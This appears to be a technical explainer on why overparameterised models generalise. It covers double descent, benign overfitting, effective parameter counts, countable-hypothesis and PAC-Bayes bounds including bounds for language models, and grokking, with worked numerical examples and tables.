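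### Why the error peaks and then falls

Fitting n examples exactly with p coefficients means solving n equations in p unknowns. If p is well below n, there is usually no exact solution, and least squares averages out much of the noise. If p = n, there is exactly one solution, and it fits every label, including the noise, even if that requires very large coefficients. If p is greater than n, there are infinitely many solutions, and some have much smaller coefficients.

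A single training example is enough to show the effect. Suppose its label of 1 is pure noise, so the correct coefficients are all zero. If the model has one feature, with a value of 0.1 in this example, the only exact fit has a coefficient of 10. A new input with a feature value of 1 then gets a prediction of 10 instead of 0. If the model gains 99 more features with values of 1 or −1, the minimum-norm solution spreads the label over all the features, so no coefficient is larger than about 0.01. On a new input, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the prediction is typically off by only about 0.1.

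Adding features can never raise the minimum norm once an exact fit exists, because setting the new coefficients to zero preserves the smaller model's solution. Belkin and colleagues illustrated the fall in norm by fitting ten points on a curve with random features shaped like a bent line. Models with 40 and 4,000 features both passed through all ten points, but the length of the coefficient vector, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

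Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, tested whether the small norm causes the second descent. They fitted 3,000 MNIST digits with random features and a tiny penalty that pulled the coefficients towards a chosen point. When that point was zero, double descent appeared. As they moved the point further from zero, the error beyond the threshold grew, until the second descent vanished. For the error to fall again, the learner must therefore not only have many exact fits available but also choose a good one.

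In least squares, gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm exact fit without a penalty if the coefficients start at zero. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, and only one exact fit is a sum of such multiples. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) includes a short proof that this fit has the minimum norm.

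The features determine which rules have a small norm. Caruana and colleagues' failed polynomial of order 20 was at the threshold, with one coefficient per point. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, went past the threshold with Legendre polynomials, a standard family in which higher degrees have smaller values on average. A term of degree 10 needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as that of a constant term of the same typical size, so the minimum-norm solution fits the data with low-degree terms where it can and uses high-degree terms mainly to fit the noise.

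Lavie and colleagues then changed the scale of the polynomials, which changes how strongly the minimum norm favours low degrees, and averaged the error over three target curves. Below the threshold, the error depended heavily on the number of polynomials but not on their scale. Above it, almost any sufficiently large number worked well, and the scale had a moderate effect. They see this as a practical reason to make a model very large when it can be trained only once.

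### Linear regression with independent features

Hastie and colleagues worked out the whole curve for linear regression. In their simplest case, the features are independent with variance 1 and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which is the variance of the label that the features explain, and let γ be the number of parameters per example. As the model and the data grow together, the excess error of the minimum-norm solution, meaning its squared error beyond the noise, tends to

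σ² × γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r² × (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

Below the threshold there is no bias, and the variance grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Above it, the training inputs cover only n of the p directions in feature space, so the solution misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the signal on average. This missed signal is the bias, which grows with γ, while the variance shrinks because the noise spreads over more coefficients.

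In the table, σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The last column gives the error when the learner also adds a penalty on squared coefficients, set to the best possible strength.

| Parameters per example | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Excess error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
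| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.19 |

Here the error does not fall as low in the second descent as in the first. The second descent reaches its lowest point, 3.47, at about 1.8 parameters per example, and beyond that the error rises towards 5, the error of always predicting zero. A model with half as many parameters as examples has an error of only 1. Small models do so well because every model in this calculation, whatever its size, contains every feature that affects the label, so extra size has drawbacks but does not improve the approximation.

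Larger models can predict better than small ones when the small ones lack relevant features. Hastie and colleagues study a case where the share of the signal missing from the model shrinks as the model grows. If that share is 1/(1 + γ), where γ is the number of features per example, and the noise and signal are as before, models with fewer features than examples have a test error of at least 5, while a model with five features per example has an error of about 4.6.

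The gain is much greater if all the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities that determine the label. Each new feature gives more information about the same quantities, and the measurement noise averages out. With 400 examples, 20 hidden quantities, a signal of 1 and no other noise in the labels, Hastie and colleagues' formulas give a squared error on new labels of at best 0.18 with fewer features than examples, but 0.05 at two features per example and 0.015 at five. In this setting the error keeps falling as features are added beyond the threshold, and for very large models the best penalty is zero.

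### More examples can raise the error

The table also describes a model of fixed size trained on more and more data. With 1,000 features, the rows from bottom to top correspond to 200, 500, 909, 1,111 and 2,000 examples. Going from 500 examples to 909 triples the error, from 3.5 to 10.45, because the extra examples bring the model close to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect.

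Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that, for certain linear models with features of equal variance, an optimal penalty on squared coefficients removes the peak in test error, whether the model or the sample grows. With that penalty, every increase in data lowers the error in these models. Hastie and colleagues showed that cross-validation finds a penalty that is as good in the limit, so practitioners can choose one without knowing the noise level.

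Physicists varied the number of training examples and noticed a peak in test error long before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to experiments on artificial data by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical result, proving for particular settings that the solution improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from 1. In 2000 Robert Duin found similar curves on real data by adding features.

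Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked the pattern because classical statistics used small fixed sets of features or regularised its models. Loog and colleagues disagree that anyone overlooked it, but they credit the 2019 paper with extending the finding well beyond linear regression, to neural networks and random forests. They also point out that test error has no peak for some methods, such as support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the largest margin and improved steadily in Duin's experiments.

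### Directions in which noise does little harm

Beyond the threshold, the learner still fits every wrong label. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when the minimum-norm solution can do this and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, and set aside the k largest. Two effective ranks describe the rest:

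r(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

R(k) = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

If m equal variances remain, both ranks are m, and if a few large ones dominate, both are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a certain constant times the number of examples n. Unless k* is comparable to n, noise of variance σ² in the labels adds

σ² × (k*/n + n/R(k*))

to the true error, up to constant factors. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R(k*) and r(0)/n all tend to zero as n grows, where λ₁ is scaled to 1. Inputs need a few important directions and a very large number of unimportant ones, far more than there are examples, with a small total variance.

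Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and a million directions with variance 0.0001. The variances after the first ten sum to 100, so r(10) is a million and k* is 10. The bracket is 0.01 + 0.001, so the noise adds about 1% of its variance to the test error, up to the constants.

The unimportant part of each training input has a squared length of about 100, so a small change to the coefficients along it can fit that example's noise. As in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a new input's unimportant part is almost at right angles to those of all the training inputs. Fitting an error of size 1 in one training example therefore moves the new prediction by only about 0.001, and fitting a thousand such errors with random signs moves it by about 0.03. The squared effect is 0.001, which is the term n/R(k*).

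The unimportant directions also act like a penalty on the ten important coefficients, shrinking them by about 9%. The total variance of the unimportant directions must therefore stay small relative to n. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the important coefficients would shrink by about half.

Benign overfitting is easy to produce if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples, but in a fixed infinite-dimensional space it occurs only under narrow conditions. Bartlett and colleagues considered the case where the variance in the kth direction is proportional to k^(−α) × (ln(k + 1))^(−β), and found that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1.

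Mallinar and colleagues worked out what happens outside that narrow range. They studied kernel regression, which is minimum-norm regression on an infinite set of features, as the number of noisy examples grows without limit in a fixed input space.

| Variance of the i-th direction | Limit of the squared error on noisy labels | Type of overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i × (log i)^α), α > 1 | σ² | Benign |
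| 1/i^α, α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| 1/i^(log i), or falling faster | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The derivation relies on an approximate error formula from physics, but the experiments matched it closely. The Laplace kernel, a common choice that gives jagged fitted curves, has α = 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs. Its error therefore tends to twice the noise variance in one dimension and 1.1 times in ten. The smoother Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. Any fixed positive penalty on the coefficients makes overfitting benign for both kernels.

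The Gaussian kernel is also the limit that the random-wave model in Belkin and colleagues' first experiment approaches as more waves are added, and it predicted best in that experiment. The two results are compatible because "catastrophic" describes overfitting as the amount of noisy data grows without limit in a fixed number of dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues found that when the inputs have more dimensions, the error starts to diverge only at larger sample sizes, and images have hundreds of dimensions. Overfitting is also catastrophic at the peak of the double descent curve, even for models that overfit harmlessly at larger sizes.

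### Deep networks and noisy labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported this pattern across a variety of modern deep learning tasks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). In one experiment, they trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, with increasingly wide layers on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the training labels wrong (Windows on Theory, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, 2019). Test error peaked around the width at which the network could just fit the training set. Training lasted for up to 4,000 passes through the data, according to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024).

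Nakkiran and colleagues defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error, a measure that reflects both model size and training time. They conjectured that raising this number lowers the test error except near the threshold at which it equals the number of training examples, where the error may rise. The conjecture explains how more data can hurt, since a network well beyond the threshold on a small training set may be right at it on a larger one. *Deep double descent*, the journal version, reports that in some cases even four times as many examples made predictions worse. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* adds that the peak in test error moved whenever a different optimiser, sample size or noise level moved the threshold.

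The peak was most prominent when the researchers added label noise. The linear formula explains this, since its variance term is proportional to σ² and the error has no peak when σ² = 0. Hastie and colleagues also found that any signal the model cannot express acts like extra noise and adds to σ². A model too simple for the true rule can therefore have a peak even on clean labels, which probably explains the peak in Belkin and colleagues' MNIST experiments.

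Ordinary training practice hides much of the effect. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that early stopping makes double descent less pronounced. In Sa-Couto and colleagues' experiments on random features, a stronger penalty on the coefficients removed the peak in test error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues found that a tuned penalty reduces the peak in neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in measurements of how language and image models improve with size, and suggests that such regularisation may be the reason.

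One of Belkin and colleagues' results depends on how they initialised their two-layer networks. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it they started from random weights. Sa-Couto and colleagues repeated the experiment on 4,200 digits and moved the point at which this reuse stopped. The fall in test error moved with that point, and when they reused weights throughout, the error kept getting worse. Reusing weights amounts to training for much longer, so the switch to random weights may have acted like early stopping. Belkin and colleagues had also trained networks from random weights at every size, and those results varied more but still clearly showed double descent. Their evidence from random features is stronger because they fitted those models by least squares, which doesn't require choosing a starting point.

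### A second descent during training

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again while a single network trains. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, studied this in three fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the training labels wrong, and measured the loss separately on correctly and wrongly labelled images.

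The largest network trained for 100,000 passes through the data. For about the first 100, it learned only the correct labels. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and the test loss rose until about 7,000 passes. After that the test loss fell again, even though the network by then fitted the wrong labels well. The two smaller networks trained for a million passes, but their test loss never fell a second time. In the smallest, the test loss rose and stayed high, while in the middle one it did not rise.

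All three networks ended with a similar fit to both the correct and the wrong labels, so an exact fit after long training is not enough to produce a second descent. For each class, Kubo and colleagues also compared the average activity of the hidden units on correctly labelled images with the average on wrongly labelled ones. These averages moved apart during training, most of all in the layers near the output. Test images that the largest network classified correctly produced activity close to that of the correctly labelled images. They propose that this separation lets the network store the wrong labels without harming its predictions on other images.

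Separation cannot be the whole explanation, because the middle network separated the two groups about as well as the largest but had no second descent. Kubo and colleagues call the final state benign overfitting. They use the term more loosely than Bartlett and colleagues do, because they did not test whether the error approaches the lowest possible level as data accumulate. Kubo and colleagues credit Heckel and colleagues with an earlier explanation, that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, so several U-shaped error curves with different timing add up to a double descent.

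### What the horizontal axis counts

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the plots for trees, boosting and linear regression combine two ways of making a model larger. The clearest case is Belkin and colleagues' experiment with decision trees, which split the inputs into regions called leaves and predict one value in each. They first added leaves to a single tree, which increases the number of parameters only until the tree fits every example. They then enlarged the model by averaging more and more fully grown trees. Test error begins its second descent exactly where the plot switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

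Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as they added leaves, and with a fixed number of leaves, it fell and levelled off as they added trees. They could move the peak or remove it by changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Boosting, which trains small trees one after another to correct earlier errors, behaved the same way.

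In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Curth and colleagues proved that, beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features. Each new feature is a combination of the original ones that depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and adding more original features only helps the n combinations capture more of the variation in the inputs. By choosing when to add combinations and when to add original features, Curth and colleagues produced test-error curves with several peaks, and second descents in models that never fitted their training data exactly.

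They then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. Each prediction in these methods is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a set of inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. For a nearest-neighbour average over k neighbours, it is n/k. For ordinary least squares on the training inputs, it equals the number of coefficients. For Hastie and colleagues' linear model with 1,000 examples, the definition gives the following figures.

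| Raw parameters | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 900 | 900 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.45 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 4.25 |

Measured on new inputs, the effective number of parameters rises as models grow towards the threshold and then falls, so by this measure the models with 2,000 and 5,000 parameters are simpler than the one with 1,100. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number for trees, boosting and random features, the models in the second descent moved back to lower values on the axis, and the curves were U-shaped again.

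The effective number of parameters is closely tied to the test error it is meant to explain. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², a prediction's variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights it puts on the training labels. The effective number on new inputs is therefore n/σ² times the average variance, so plotting test error against it amounts to plotting error against variance. The measure does correct the idea that every added parameter makes a model more complex, but it describes the trained rule on particular inputs, not the richness of the hypothesis class. Belkin and colleagues' challenge to the classical theory still stands on this point, because the VC dimension of a linear classifier grows with every feature, and bounds based on it get worse while the predictions improve.

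Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question because they had no similar way to separate the two axes there. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers some evidence that raw parameter counts are misleading for deep networks too. It reports that in the second descent, larger models can fit the training data about as well as smaller ones and yet be easier to compress.

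## Preferring simple solutions without forbidding complex ones

On three bits, a learner that kept all 256 rules but returned a simple one whenever one fitted the data did as well as a learner with only eight rules. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues for this approach more generally in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. A restriction bias removes rules from the hypothesis class, while a soft inductive bias keeps every rule available and favours some over others. Convolution is a restriction, because it deletes some connections and forces others to share a weight. A soft version would start from a fully connected network and penalise the weights that convolution would delete and any differences between the weights it would share. Training could then depart from convolution where the data justified the penalty.

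Wilson argues that restricting which rules a model can learn is unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since real problems seldom obey a neat constraint exactly. On this view, existing theory can explain why a network that can fit random labels still generalises, using a bound that depends on the complexity of the rule that training returns rather than the richness of the whole class of rules the network could learn.

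### Polynomials with a graded penalty

Caruana and colleagues' polynomial of order 20 swung wildly between the 21 points it was fitted to. Wilson fitted a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty of 2ʲ times the square of the coefficient on xʲ. A coefficient on x²⁰ is therefore penalised 1,024 times as much as an equal one on x¹⁰, so the fit uses low powers where they are enough. The polynomial fitted both a simple curve and a complicated one reasonably well. It could also fit pure noise perfectly, so the penalty had not removed its capacity.

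A second experiment compared an order-2 polynomial with two order-15 polynomials, one of which had a milder penalty of the same kind. The data came from an order-2 curve, an order-15 curve and a cosine, with 10 to 100 training points and 100 repetitions. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two on every curve and every sample size. These are small problems with a single input, and the penalty suited them. A penalty that favoured high powers would presumably have done badly.

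Wilson also reports results for neural networks with a soft preference for symmetry. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry in. Where the symmetry was only approximate, the soft preference did much better. But a preference has to reflect the right knowledge about the problem. Even with weight decay, a general-purpose penalty, Zhang and colleagues' fully connected networks predicted far worse than their convolutional ones. Restricting the model is still a simple way to supply knowledge that such a penalty lacks.

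### A separate guarantee for each rule

Suppose we give every rule h a probability P(h) before seeing the data, and these probabilities sum to at most 1. The class of rules may be infinite if it is countable, meaning its rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The neural networks that a computer can represent form a countable class, because each weight takes up finitely many bits.

For one rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the true error can exceed the training error on n examples:

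P(true error(h) ≥ training error(h) + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The classical proof uses the same t for every rule. Here each rule gets its own margin t(h), chosen so that its chance of failure is its share δP(h) of the total failure probability δ:

e^(−2n t(h)²) = δP(h)

The chance that at least one rule exceeds its margin is at most the sum of δP(h) over all rules, which is at most δ. Solving for t(h) shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

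true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. It holds for all the rules at once, so it holds for whichever rule training returns, regardless of the training method. Structural risk minimisation divides δ among classes in the same way. If all the rules have equal probability, the bound reduces to the ordinary one for a finite class.

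P(h) only divides δ among the hypotheses. The bound holds even if the learner does not use P or the true rule has a low probability under it, but a poor choice of P makes the bound looser.

The three-bit example shows how preferring simple rules affects the number of examples needed. We can give half the probability to the eight simple rules, 1/16 each, and half to the other 248, 1/496 each. For a rule h that fits all n examples, the same argument limits the true error to (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. The table gives the number of examples that guarantee a true error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

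| Learner | If a simple rule fits | If only another rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simple rules | 51 | No guarantee |
| All 256 rules, equal probabilities | 86 | 86 |
| All 256 rules, simple ones favoured | 58 | 93 |

Keeping the 248 other rules available adds only seven examples to the cost of the simple ones.

### Counting the bits in a network

One natural choice of P gives a rule the probability 2^(−b) if its description takes b bits. The probabilities sum to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another, which takes a few extra bits to ensure. The description can be a file containing the trained network, and the program that reads it can be fixed in advance.

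Take the small Inception network with 1.65 million weights, trained on 50,000 images. At 32 bits per weight, the file has about 53 million bits, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 36.6 million. At 95% confidence, the penalty is

√( (36,600,000 + 3) / 100,000 ) ≈ 19

which is useless. If a network fits into 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is 5,545 and the penalty is about 0.24. With a training error of 10%, its true error would be at most 34%. The penalty reaches 1 at about 18,000 bytes, so a useful guarantee needs fewer than 0.09 bits for each of Inception's weights.

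Whatever the file format, reproducing 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost always takes about 166,000 bits. The resulting penalty of 1.07 is too large for a good bound. The bound therefore meets the requirement Zhang and colleagues set in 2021 that a measure of generalisation must distinguish real labels from random ones.

Wilson supports the same point with a Gaussian process, showing that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still predict well. A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the data. As the experimenters altered more and more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the Gaussian process still fitted the training data without error. Its predictions stayed reasonable but steadily got worse, as with Zhang and colleagues' networks. The probability of generating the training labels from the starting distribution also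 fell, and this probability corresponds directly to a bound of the kind described next.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Many settings of a network's weights predict almost equally well, so specifying one of them exactly wastes bits. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution Q over rules instead. With confidence 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

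where the averages are over rules drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same rules. If Q contains a single rule, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), as before. Suppose that P spreads evenly over 2²⁰ values of one weight, and that 2¹⁰ neighbouring values all predict equally well. Naming one value costs 20 bits, but if Q spreads evenly over the neighbours, the cost is only 10. Solutions in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, therefore cost less.

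Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first useful numerical guarantees for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then placed a normal distribution Q around each trained solution, with a separate variance for every weight, and adjusted Q by gradient descent to lower the bound. P was a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights.

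| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | KL(Q‖P) | Test error of networks drawn from Q | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | Above 100% |

Increasing the number of weights fivefold raised KL(Q‖P) by only two thirds, while training on random labels multiplied it by 39. The best known upper limit on the smallest network's VC dimension was 26 million. The error bounds are still about five times the measured error, and they apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction.

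### How to read the 16.6% bound

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) returned to short files in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They fixed the random starting weights and a random set of directions in weight space, and trained only the distance to move along each direction. They then rounded the distances to a few values and compressed the result. More directions allow a better fit but make the file longer, so they chose the number that gave the best bound. The best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes and had an error bound of 11.6%.

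| Data | P fixed without data | P built from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

For the last column, Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, trained a network on one part of the data, centred P on it, and computed the bound from the rest. Wilson cites the resulting 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight, but he and his colleagues had warned against reading it as an explanation. The second part of the data barely changed the network, so KL(Q‖P) was close to zero and the bound amounted to measuring error on held-out images. Validation gives that guarantee for any network, and it doesn't explain why learning from the first part succeeded. The 58.2% bound is the relevant one for explanation, and it is well below the 90% error of guessing but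 far above the error of good networks.

Their experiments with damaged data are more informative than either number. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% however many directions they used. On normal photographs, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one that also had 500,000 weights, but it lost this advantage when they scrambled the pixels. Unlike the number of weights, the length of the compressed file therefore reflects how well the architecture suits the data.

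### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the next token, has no upper limit, and successive tokens in a text are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because the models had hundreds of times more weights than there were training documents, useful bounds required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged their performance. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens as the examples instead and obtained the first useful bounds for models that people deploy.

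*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound for models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With weights rounded to three bits and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound allows a generalisation gap of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with about 10.8 for guessing uniformly. The bound improves as models grow at this fixed ratio, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding does less harm.

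In 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to describe a model without listing its weights:

1. A student model generates candidate batches of text from a random number generator with a known seed.
2. A teacher model, usually trained on real text, determines which candidate the student trains on.
3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, and the process repeats.

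Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can rebuild the student. Each step takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it adds few bits when the two nearly agree. The code's length depends on how much the student learns, not on how many weights it has. For models trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, it is nearly 1 bit per weight. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, using 1 bit per weight instead of 3, with no loss from rounding, would lower the allowed gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds had favoured small image networks, but that was probably due to the compression method.

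*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead measures complexity by the internal features a model uses. Its bound on Gemma-2B's loss is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. For GPT-2 Small, a smaller model, the bound is 14.84 against 15.62 for guessing. That bound becomes useless when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000.

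The token-level guarantees are narrower than the bounds for images. They bound how much the loss would change if the next token were redrawn and the preceding text stayed fixed, so they cover new continuations of the training texts, not new documents. Compute-optimal language models also have fewer weights than training tokens, so their success is less puzzling than that of image networks with 33 weights per example.

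### Grokking

A preference for simple rules can also take effect late in training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on half of the table for division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect only after close to a million. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

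The usual explanation is that the network first memorises and later moves to a simpler solution that fits equally well. Half of the table has 4,656 entries, and storing one answer takes 6.6 bits, so a memorised solution needs about 30,700 bits, which is too many for the bound for perfect fits to give any guarantee. If the division rule fits into 100 bytes, the same bound limits the true error to 12%. Both solutions have zero training error, so something else, such as weight decay, must drive the move.

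The sweep of weight decay strengths described earlier fits this account, but the network mentioned above learned modular addition without weight decay, so the penalty is not the only possible source of pressure towards simple solutions. Wilson also cites work that found grokking in linear models. Delayed generalisation alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has replaced a lookup table with an algorithm.

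### A dimension for each trained network

The countable-hypothesis bound needs a positive probability for each single rule, which is awkward when weights vary continuously. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* measures the probability of a rule's neighbourhood instead. If B(f, ε) is the set of rules within distance ε of the trained rule f, the pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is

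ln( 1 / P(B(f, ε)) )

In the single-weight example, where 2¹⁰ of the 2²⁰ values are good neighbours, the pointwise dimension is 10 ln 2. The generalisation gap is at most a constant times ε + √(pointwise dimension / n), plus a small term for confidence. A larger ε gives a more probable neighbourhood but a cruder approximation to f, and one can choose the best ε for each trained network.

For fully connected networks, the bound on the gap becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

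√( (1/n) × sum over layers of (inputs + outputs) × effective dimension of the inputs )

The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs to a layer vary appreciably. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but if its inputs vary in only ten directions, it contributes (1,000 + 1,000) × 10 = 20,000 to the sum. In the paper's experiments, this total fell as networks grew, so a larger class produced a trained rule with lower complexity. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero.

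The unconditional form of the result depends on the unknown source of the examples as well as on the sample, so it does not give a certificate that one can compute from training data. A second form uses only the sample, but needs an extra condition on the features. The paper leaves open whether natural properties of the features guarantee that condition.

### Where the preference comes from

Standard networks have no explicit penalty on long descriptions, so their preference for simple rules must come from elsewhere, possibly the architecture. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels. For ResNet-50 on two-class versions of three image collections, the bound correctly ranked MNIST as easiest and CIFAR-10 as hardest, and it rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. A standard PAC-Bayes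 measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same value for all three collections. Since the random-weight probability does not depend on training, the architecture must already favour rules that suit images. However, they computed this probability with a Gaussian process that approximates the network, so it cannot capture the features that a real network learns.

Wilson thinks volume matters more. As networks grow, flat solutions may occupy an ever larger share of the weight space that fits the data, so almost any search would find one. He cites Geiping and colleagues, who found that gradient descent on the full training set, without the randomness of small batches, came close to ordinary stochastic training. He also cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until some fitted the data and found that these generalised competitively too. Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 bounds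 for the same network on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, at 74.7% for stochastic training and 75.3% for full-batch training.

The optimiser does have some influence. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the loss was 11.8 times as sharply curved around large-batch solutions as around small-batch ones, and associated this with a 1.61-percentage-point difference in the generalisation gap. The study is small, and rescaling a network's weights can change how flat a solution looks without changing its predictions. The effect is also modest beside the 33 points that separated a convolutional network from a fully connected one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

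The three accounts are compatible. In Lavie and colleagues' Legendre example, the features were scaled so that low-degree curves needed smaller weights, and gradient descent found the exact fit with the smallest weight norm. For deep networks, the evidence suggests that the preference for simple solutions comes mostly from the architecture and that the optimiser mainly refines it, but nobody has directly measured how much each contributes.

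### Bounds on a compressed substitute

Most of these guarantees apply to a substitute for the network that people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 models covers versions with weights rounded to 2 bits, so it may not hold for the originals. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), an AI agent develops a model using a validation set and writes a short message from which another model is rebuilt. A message of at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a penalty of about 10 percentage points with 50,000 validation examples, but the guarantee covers only the rebuilt model. If that model performs as well as the original, the original's strategy probably did not depend on quirks of the validation set.

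Zhang and Louis raise a deeper objection, arguing that the bound is tight mainly because compression damages the fit to the training data. On their account, it measures the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises. When they reproduced the 2022 compression method with growing amounts of data, the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error, while the complexity term barely changed, on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The complexity term may have stayed flat partly because they fixed the number of trained directions, which Lotfi and colleagues adjusted to the problem. The objection still applies to the original network, which fits its training data almost perfectly while the compressed one does not. Good bounds show that a simple rule can capture much of what the network learned, but not that training succeeded because it found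 that rule.

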